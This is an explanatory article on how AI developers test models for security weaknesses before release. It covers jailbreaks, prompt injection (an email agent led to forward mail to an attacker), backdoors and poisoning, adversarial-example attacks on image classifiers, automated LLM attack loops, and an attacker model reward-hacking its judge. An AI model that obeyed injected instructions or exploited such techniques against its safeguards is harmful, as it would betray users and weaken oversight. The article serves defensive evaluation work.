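# How AI developers test their own models for security vulnerabilities before release

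## What developers look for and when they look

Companies usually test a machine learning model for security weaknesses before releasing it. Staff attack the model with hostile inputs, search the training data for material that may have been planted, inspect the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), and ask people to make it fail (red teaming). A self-assessment is security testing that the developer plans, runs and interprets itself. An external evaluator is a tester outside the developer's organisation. The methods are older than chatbots. Researchers had shown by 2004 how to get spam past simple learned filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards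 and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, recounts this history.

In the weeks before Anthropic released its large language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the model could have had many kinds of vulnerability. A user might have found a phrasing that got it to give instructions for a weapon. It might have refused such a request when asked outright but complied ten messages into a friendly conversation. While operating somebody's computer, it might have followed orders hidden in the text of a web page. Somebody might have planted documents on the web years earlier that trained it to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appeared. The filters around the model might also have had gaps.

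Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests made on the model at release, gives mixed results. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity way around its cyber safeguards. On every reported test of hidden instructions, the model did about as well as its predecessor or better. When it acted as an agent, using tools to take actions, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but these tests left out the finished product's extra safeguards. How serious these risks are depends on who the attacker is, what access they have and how often they try.

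### Vulnerabilities, attackers and success rates

In ordinary computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit, roughly as Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) define it in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. For a learned model, the definition has to be a little wider, covering any property of the model or its surrounding system that lets someone make the model violate its intended behaviour. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock has a vulnerability only if its developer meant it to refuse, so a tester needs the developer's policy as well as the model.

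A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In one threat model for Opus 5.5, the attacker is a stranger with a paid account who wants weapon instructions, knows nothing about the weights and can change only their own messages. In another, the attacker owns a web page, never talks to the model and wants a user's private files. A model that is safe against one of these attackers can still be vulnerable to the other.

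White-box access means testing with the model's weights and internals, and black-box access means testing with only its inputs and outputs. Grey-box access falls in between, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model, but testing with it shows how the system does against the worst case, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Black-box access limits attackers less than it might seem to, because recent attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attack developed on a freely downloadable model often works on a closed one.

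Developers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated judging rule. The rate is easy to misread because it depends on how many attempts are allowed. For chemical-weapons safeguards, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the chance of a break within one attempt, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁵, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests fail however often they are repeated, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it. For prompt injection (the hidden-instruction attack above), the same tracker reports the chance of a success within 15 attacks. On that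 measure the models ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The 2.3% and 5.7% figures are therefore not comparable. The judging rule can matter just as much as the number of attempts, since a judge who counts any vague, half-helpful answer as a success will report a higher rate than one who checks whether the instructions would work.

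### Four classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong or hostile outputs, extract private information and, for generative models, unlock uses that the owner has blocked. Extracting private data is a large field in itself. When developers ask whether somebody could make a model misbehave, they are mostly thinking of four kinds of attack.

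An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration can be physical. When researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, a classifier misread the signs, though people still recognised them. The attacker exploits an existing weakness without changing the model.

Data poisoning is planting material in training data to change what the trained model does. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. With the same access, a more careful attacker can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), of Sandia National Laboratories, reproduce two cases in *Test and Evaluation of Systems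 with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. In one, a small mark makes a digit classifier read a 7 as a 0. In the other, a sticker makes a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a different sign, such as a speed limit.

A sticker on a road sign can be an adversarial example or the trigger of a backdoor. The difference lies in the training data, so someone who only watches the classifier fail may not be able to tell which it is. This is one reason why it matters so much what testers have access to.

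A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what it was trained to refuse. In one version, the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would refuse if the word were typed normally. Other jailbreaks work gradually over a series of harmless-looking messages, and developers now test for these separately. For example, OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one entry for jailbreaks and another for multi-turn jailbreaks.

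Finally, in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. (NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this form indirect prompt injection.) For example, an attacker sends an email to someone whose email program has a built-in model. The email contains instructions to forward certain other emails to the attacker, and the model does so. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The difference matters for testing because a model that is good at spotting bad intentions in its user won't necessarily be good at ignoring a stranger's instructions in a document.

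### Why a learned flaw is not like a bug

A security bug in a program usually comes from an identifiable piece of faulty code. Engineers find the code, correct it and publish a notice. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023) says the standard notices include a unique identifier, the affected software and the severity.

A classifier that misreads a sign with stickers on it may have no bug in its code. The error comes from millions of weights, none of them wrong by itself, that training adjusted to improve performance on the training data. One explanation Vassilev and colleagues offer is that models rely on image features that predict the right label but don't match what people see. If so, the classifier's accuracy and its errors come from the same features, which would help explain why training it on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

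A fix may also just move the failure elsewhere. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests drawn in keyboard characters, users may still get through with Morse code, Pig Latin, or a language that the safety training barely covered, because the model learned to understand far more ways of asking than it learned to refuse. The multi-turn results for Opus 5.5 show a somewhat similar pattern. Compared with its predecessor, the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A developer who retested only the biological questions would have missed the decline. Anthropic does not claim that one change caused the other, and the executive summary alone could not establish that.

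Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore does not eliminate the risk. The result is of limited practical use, because it gives little indication of how long finding such a prompt would take, and most security depends on attacks being difficult to carry out. Developers have test results, but not the kind of proof that cryptographers can often give that an attack cannot work under stated conditions.

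Prompt injection is a partial exception because its cause can be identified. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream of text. Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers learned to pass commands and data separately. Nobody has yet found an equally clean way to separate the two for language models.

### What each stage of development allows

During data collection there is no model yet, so developers can only test the data. Large datasets often come as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The check for this is simple in principle. The dataset's publisher posts a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and anyone who downloads a file compares its hash with the posted one. This catches content that changed after the publisher computed the hash, but misses poisoned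 content that was already there. To find that, the developer has to search the data itself, which may be very difficult in a very large collection. Both checks require access to the data, and few developers of large models publish even the key details of their sources.

In the next stage, pre-training, a language model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text. The developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in training, and can test each one. A jailbreak test would be of little use at this stage because the model has not yet learned the refusals that a jailbreak tries to bypass. Capability tests are useful because they indicate how much harm a later jailbreak could do. They require access to the checkpoints, which normally stay inside the company.

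Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, so jailbreak tests become meaningful at this stage. Anyone with black-box access can try prompts. A tester with the weights can also calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to comply, and can look inside the model for backdoors. Looking for backdoors is still useful this late because researchers have shown that they can survive both fine-tuning and safety training. A tester who controls the training process can also build a second model for comparison, which helps because an outsider who meets refusals cannot easily tell whether a model is unwilling or incapable. Anthropic, for example, tested a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

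Prompt injection becomes a practical threat once the developer connects the model to a browser, an inbox or a code interpreter. To test for it, developers have a working agent, with its tools, read documents that contain malicious instructions. This doesn't require the model's weights, so an outsider with access to the product can run the test nearly as well as the developer.

When deciding whether to release a model, the developer evaluates its capabilities together with its safeguards, which are any protections around or inside the model. Developers can easily overlook which version they tested. Companies often compress models by storing the weights at lower precision, and Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can exploit common compression methods so that a model that looks benign at full precision turns harmful once compressed, which a test of the original would not reveal.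 The form of release also changes the threat model. If the company publishes the weights, attackers can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Release also happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research measures include sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and alignment tests and close monitoring apply once staff start using the model. Because a model can do damage before any customer sees it, some tests have to come well before launch.

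### The model and the system around it

Customers rarely use a model without added safeguards. A product usually filters inputs or outputs and limits which tools the model may use, and someone may also monitor it for abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding agent released in November 2025, treats safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injections as part of the model, and the sandbox and network access controls as part of the product. Anthropic's low refusal rate for Opus 5.5 as an agent is a result for the model and does not show how often an attacker would succeed against the product.

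Developers need to attack the assembled system to learn how often attacks succeed, because they can't reliably calculate that rate from tests of its parts. Suppose a model produces harmful output in response to 5% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of harmful outputs. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get through. But many filters are themselves language models, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor. An odd encoding that gets past the model may get past the filter for the same reason, and in the worst case 5% of attacks still succeed.

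That test also has to count false positives, the harmless requests that the filter blocks. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards while it works to reduce false positives.

A full system can be less safe than the bare model because the components around the model have weaknesses of their own. Smith and colleagues criticise academic evaluations for examining models in isolation. They list more mundane ways to subvert a deployed model, which jailbreak testing would not find: replacing the saved model file, editing the configuration file that sets the threshold for an alarm, or altering data before it reaches the model.

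### What the developer has that others lack

The developer has large advantages in testing its own model. It has the weights, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints, and it can begin months before anyone else has anything to test. It can also log users' queries, their settings and the model version that answers. Isaac and Reno recommend keeping these logs but caution that storage costs grow quickly. Smith and colleagues argue that many design decisions are hard to reconstruct from a deployed system, and that access to the data, the algorithm and the experiments behind it significantly improves an assessment.

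Developers' head start is less secure than their other advantages because it ends at release, when many more people start looking for vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues note that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. They also want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it, but observe that this is difficult and slow, so defences often look strong until somebody else attacks them. A team that has spent a year fixing certain kinds of vulnerability will tend to look for more of the same kind. The team also works for a company that wants to release the model, and Smith and colleagues recommend that assessors be independent of the development team, partly to protect them from career retaliation. Most public data on model safety nevertheless comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica, so its reliability depends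 heavily on whether developers' access to their models makes up for their blind spots and their interest in the result.

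## Testing classifiers against adversarial inputs

Image classifiers provide unusually good evidence about how well people test their own defences. Researchers can state the attacker's limits as a number, they often publish the code for their defences, and anyone who doubts a result can run a stronger attack. Two teams, one in 2018 and one in 2020, attacked a total of 22 published defences this way and got past 20 of them, at least in part. The researchers who developed these defences had full access to their own models, and most had tried to break them.

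### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst change of size at most ε (epsilon). Size can be measured with different norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every number in the image can move by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. This lets each colour value move by up to about 3% of its range, which people barely notice.

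For an image x with correct label y, finding the worst change δ means solving

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where the loss L is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. Researchers call this the inner maximisation because adversarial training, the defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, puts it inside a minimisation. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make this maximum as small as possible, on average, over the training data.

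For a linear classifier with two inputs, the smallest change that flips the decision can be calculated exactly. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is −0.5, and the classifier answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the score falls most when they lower the first coordinate by ε, which subtracts 2ε, and raise the second by ε, which subtracts another ε. The score becomes 0.3 − 3ε, so the decision flips when ε reaches 0.1. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the worst change points in the opposite direction to the weight vector and lowers the score by √5 × ε, so the decision flips when ε reaches about 0.134.

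The worst ℓ∞ change of size ε lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Images are so vulnerable partly because this sum has many terms. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even if the weights average only 0.02 in absolute value, moving every number by 8/255 can shift the score by about 1.9.

### Projected gradient descent

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so testers have to search for the worst change. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it:

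1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each number in the image, this shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
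5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, and check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, each round computes xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

This example uses the same linear classifier, with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.05, and starts at the input itself for simplicity. The first step reaches (0.45, 0.25), where the score is 0.15. The second reaches (0.40, 0.30), where the score is 0. The third would reach (0.35, 0.35), but each coordinate would then be 0.15 from its starting value, which is more than ε allows, so the projection returns the point to (0.38, 0.32). The score there is −0.06, so the decision has flipped.

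PGD finds the exact worst case when the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the gradient varies, so the search can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a successful change exists elsewhere. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starting points.

### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90. The classifier's robust accuracy is at most 50%, because anyone can check that the 40 examples fool it. The other 50 images may be robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of them. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and the same problem affects any test that relies on failed attempts.

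Using several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester combines the results image by image. If a second attack also breaks 40 images, but the first attack did not break 25 of them, robust accuracy is at most 25%. Reporting the two attacks separately would give 50% for each. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

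AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, turns this idea into a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses it, lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One uses the usual loss, while the other targets particular wrong classes and uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

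AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so testers cannot weaken the test by choosing bad ones. It also checks automatically whether its searches have converged. But it runs the same four attacks whatever the defence, and its result is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack.

### Certified robustness

A certificate gives a lower bound, with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. For large networks, a common way to get one is randomised smoothing. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p of winning on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, then no change with Euclidean length below

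R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the winning label cannot lose its majority until the cloud has moved by at least R.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The developer has to estimate p from samples, which limits how large R can be. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of about 0.95. More noise would allow a larger R, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

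The guarantee covers only changes with a Euclidean length below R, and an attacker who alters all 3,072 numbers slightly can exceed that length. To convert R into a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes, the developer has to divide it by √3072, which turns 0.32 into about 1.5/255, far below the usual 8/255. The guarantee does not cover stickers or rotations that change the image by more than R. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to process each image many times, so it does not hold if the company deploys the original network to save money. Even where the guarantee holds, the classifier's answer may be wrong, because the guarantee ensures only that small changes won't alter it.

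*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites an attack that exploits that last gap, the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. It changes an image by more than the certified size, but in ways that look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour, until the classifier gives it a wrong label with a strong certificate. The theorem still holds, but users would be wrong to treat a certificate as a sign that an image is safe.

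### The 2018 re-tests and gradient masking

PGD needs gradients that point towards a change that will fool the classifier. Gradient masking happens when a defence makes those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly.

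Some defences made the gradient nonexistent or wrong. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the image usually leave the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

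Other defences added randomness. One resized each image at random and padded it with zeros, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. The paper proposing it called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over random draws. PixelDefend first cleaned each image with a generative model. This took so many steps of computation that gradients passing back through them shrank towards zero, but the smooth substitute also worked against this defence.

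| Defence | Accuracy under its authors' attacks | Accuracy in the re-test by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of five input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The rows are not comparable because the datasets and limits differ. The thermometer result is the most worrying of the four because the encoding made the model worse. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under the same limit. The encoding's developers had trained the model against their own weak attack, and it learned to resist only that attack. Both methods that survived the re-test were forms of adversarial training.

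### The 2020 re-tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that researchers tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general, but they reported on every defence they selected. Twelve of the thirteen research teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

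One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its developers ran PGD for 20 to 40 steps, also tried adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the model, and reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump around without reliably improving. They then plotted the loss close to an image and found plateaus with sudden drops between them, all within a change of 0.1%. Because the gradient on a plateau doesn't reflect the nearby drops, they averaged it over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed the drops out. An attack using 100 steps of this averaged gradient reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

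Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how its class scores changed. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector picked up both the images that PGD tends to produce, about which the model is abnormally confident, and those from attacks that look for the smallest change, which sit abnormally close to a boundary between classes. To evade it, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched. This alone cut detection to 17%, or 10% for a stronger version of the detector. When they also made the scores match under added noise, detection fell to zero.

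Some defences failed for very simple reasons. One classifier used so much internal randomness that it mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until it was mislabelled. Another defence included a step that took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. This does nothing mathematically, but rounding errors ruined the gradients, and removing the step broke the defence.

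None of this required new techniques. The common mistakes were to reuse an attack that had broken some earlier defence, to stop the search too early, and to maximise a loss that did not correspond to a successful attack, so that even a perfect search could fail. All three make accuracy look higher, and a researcher who hopes the defence works has little reason to question a high number. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original tests failed to support the ideas behind the defences, not that those ideas are worthless.

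### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients. A developer can check for all of them with ordinary tools:

- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. With thermometer encoding, adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the authors' white-box attack left it at 80%.
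- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the change. An attacker who can turn every image into the same grey square should be able to reduce accuracy at least to the level of guessing, and in practice to zero.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient-based search found nothing.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Running the attack for longer and from more starting points is also worthwhile. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating the attack can often lower the classifier's measured accuracy by 10% or more.

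Passing these checks is weak evidence that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences mask gradients without showing them. Tramèr and colleagues likewise saw no clear warning signs in the original results for the noise-based detector, but its accuracy under attack still fell to zero.

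### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, runs AutoAttack on all entries so that researchers no longer evaluate their own models. Its organisers consider adaptive attacks valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. They instead restrict which kinds of model can enter, and invite outsiders to submit better attacks. This compromise can make models look more robust than they are. On the early leaderboard, a k-Winners-Take-All model kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an adaptive attack designed by hand had reduced accuracy to almost zero, though on a different network.

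In November 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at the 8/255 limit, and an ordinary undefended model had 0%. The best figure is now 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July preprint that compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The model with that score labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so barely visible changes cause it to mislabel about another 18% of CIFAR-10's small photographs, which fall into ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best model reaches 62.12% at half that limit. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress has either stalled or moved elsewhere.

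Bunzel also compares the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images with that of undefended models of the same or similar design. The robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the gap is 7.6 points, but this number is rougher because more than half of the comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably decide that this loss of accuracy is too large.

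AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026). But Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single ε, because one model can be stronger against small changes and another against large ones. When they varied ε on ImageNet, all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places. They propose finding the smallest change that fools the model for each image (0.1 in the linear example) and plotting the share of images the model still classifies correctly at every ε.

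Their combinations of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under ℓ∞ and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2, with far fewer computations under ℓ2. They also measure how close each combination comes to the best result from a large pool of attacks. This comparison is more informative than a score alone, but an attack outside the pool could still do better.

The other possibility is to automate the adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had said was impossible. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences that had been rewritten as course exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. These results were published in March 2025 and agents have become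 much better at programming since, so the figures are probably a poor guide to what a developer could automate now.

### Toolkits and their upkeep

Developers rarely write these attacks from scratch. Toolkits such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and CleverHans provide ready-made code for generating adversarial inputs and measuring a model's accuracy on them. The developer connects a model, then chooses an attack, a norm and an ε. Many toolkits can also apply defences such as adversarial training. ART has 74 attacks and 37 defences, and CleverHans has 18 attacks and one defence. Toolkits save a lot of work, but the developer still has to decide which part of a new defence to attack and which loss to use, and those choices determined the results of the 2020 re-tests.

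Old code also stops working. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code from 211 papers on defences and succeeded with only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing documentation. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied whether the toolkits fare better. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison and added 17 by searching GitHub with 43 terms and checking 334 candidates by hand. They counted a tool as active if its main branch had received at least one change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

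By that rule, 5 of the 28 tools were active, 22 were inactive and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. ART was active. CleverHans was inactive, although more GitHub users had starred it than any other tool in the study. AutoAttack was inactive too, with its last change in 2023. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of such tools go inactive within 40.63 months of their first change, and that about 30% are still active after five years. (One passage of the paper gives a median of 34.7 months instead, without explaining the difference.)

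An inactive tool may still work well. Stability is partly an advantage for AutoAttack, because changing its attacks would make old and new scores hard to compare. The study also covers only public code, so it would miss a company that maintains its own copy.

A testing tool that runs smoothly but lacks the newer attacks is more dangerous than one that crashes on the latest version of a machine learning framework, because developers will notice the crash but get no warning that the reported robust accuracy is too high. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that developers record the tool's exact version, settings and software dependencies whenever they use its results as evidence of safety.

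## Automated attacks on language models before release

Developers build programs that write prompts, send them to the model, check the replies and try again, because language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, the ready-made attack that runs unchanged on almost any classifier. These programs can try thousands of prompts on each checkpoint, long before outsiders have access. As with classifiers, though, a failed attack does little to show that a model is secure. In 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

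### The attack loop

A tester starts with a goal that the model should refuse to help with, such as getting instructions for making a nerve agent. An attacker program, usually another language model, writes a prompt intended to achieve the goal, and the target model replies. A judge, often a third language model, scores the reply, perhaps from 1 for a flat refusal to 10 for usable instructions. The attacker receives the score, and often the reply itself, and writes another prompt. If the target refused a direct request but revealed a little when the request was part of a story, the attacker will probably try more stories. This repeats until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

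*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the twelve defences, divides each round of an attack into four steps: propose some candidates, score them, select the best and update the method for proposing more. PGD works in roughly the same way, using the gradient to propose candidates and the loss to score them. Proposals and scores are harder to get for language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts and scoring is often subjective.

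In a prompt injection test, the attacker program writes part of an email, web page or file instead of the user's message. The judge then checks what the agent did, for example whether it sent a message to the wrong address.

### Types of attacker

In the simplest automated test, the developer collects prompts that got past the safeguards of earlier models and sends each one, unchanged, to the new model. The test is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether old weaknesses have come back. It is a much weaker measure of resistance to new attacks, especially if the developer trained the model on the same or similar prompts.

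Gradient search requires access to the model's weights. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a forbidden request. In each round it uses the gradient to guess which replacements would make the model more likely to comply, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The gradient predicts the effect of a replacement only roughly, because it is accurate for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

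Another language model can search for attacks by writing new versions of earlier attempts, using their scores as a guide. Nasr and colleagues built a search of this kind that imitates evolution. It keeps a pool of past attempts, picks some that scored well and some at random, and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them. A separate critic model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

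Reinforcement learning also changes the attacker's own weights, making strategies that earned high scores more likely. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker went through 32 sessions for each example, with five tries per session, and saw the reply and the score after each try. Against one defence it made almost no progress at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved rapidly. Training an attacker takes more effort than prompting one, but the developer can reuse the trained attacker on later models.

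| Attacker | Access to the target | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Outputs only | One query per prompt |
| Gradient search (GCG) | Weights | 256,000 queries for one 20-token string |
| Search by a language model | Outputs only, though extra scores help | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs and a score | 32 sessions of five tries per example, plus training the attacker |

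A developer has an advantage over customers even with attack methods that don't need the model's weights. If the judge scores each attempt only as a success or failure, the attacker can't tell which refusals came closer to success. Nasr and colleagues therefore based part of the reinforcement-learning score on the probability the target model assigned to the forbidden answer. This probability can rise while the model is still refusing, which shows the attacker that it is getting closer, but customers who see only the finished text can't measure it.

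### When the judge is wrong

A judge can count a harmless reply as a successful attack or miss a real success. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attack attempts and 20 succeed, a true success rate of 2%. If the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, it will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones, for a measured rate of 6.7%.

If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the rate measured by the judge will be about 5.9%, so a large improvement will look small. For a model with a true rate of 60%, the judge's errors lead to an underestimate of 56%.

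A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the first case, the corrected rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the developer had measured that rate as 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%.

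Repeated attempts increase the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, its mistakes are independent, and the attacker gets 15 tries at each goal, a model that never gave harmful help would still appear to fail on about 54% of the goals (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

In practice, a judge's mistakes aren't independent, because the attacker searches for high scores, including those the judge gives by mistake. Exploiting these mistakes is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues had an attacker try to make a model print a phrase, and let the attacker choose both the phrase and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the attack scored high but revealed almost nothing about the defence. A judge can also give a low score to a prompt that worked, and the attacker will then probably abandon it.

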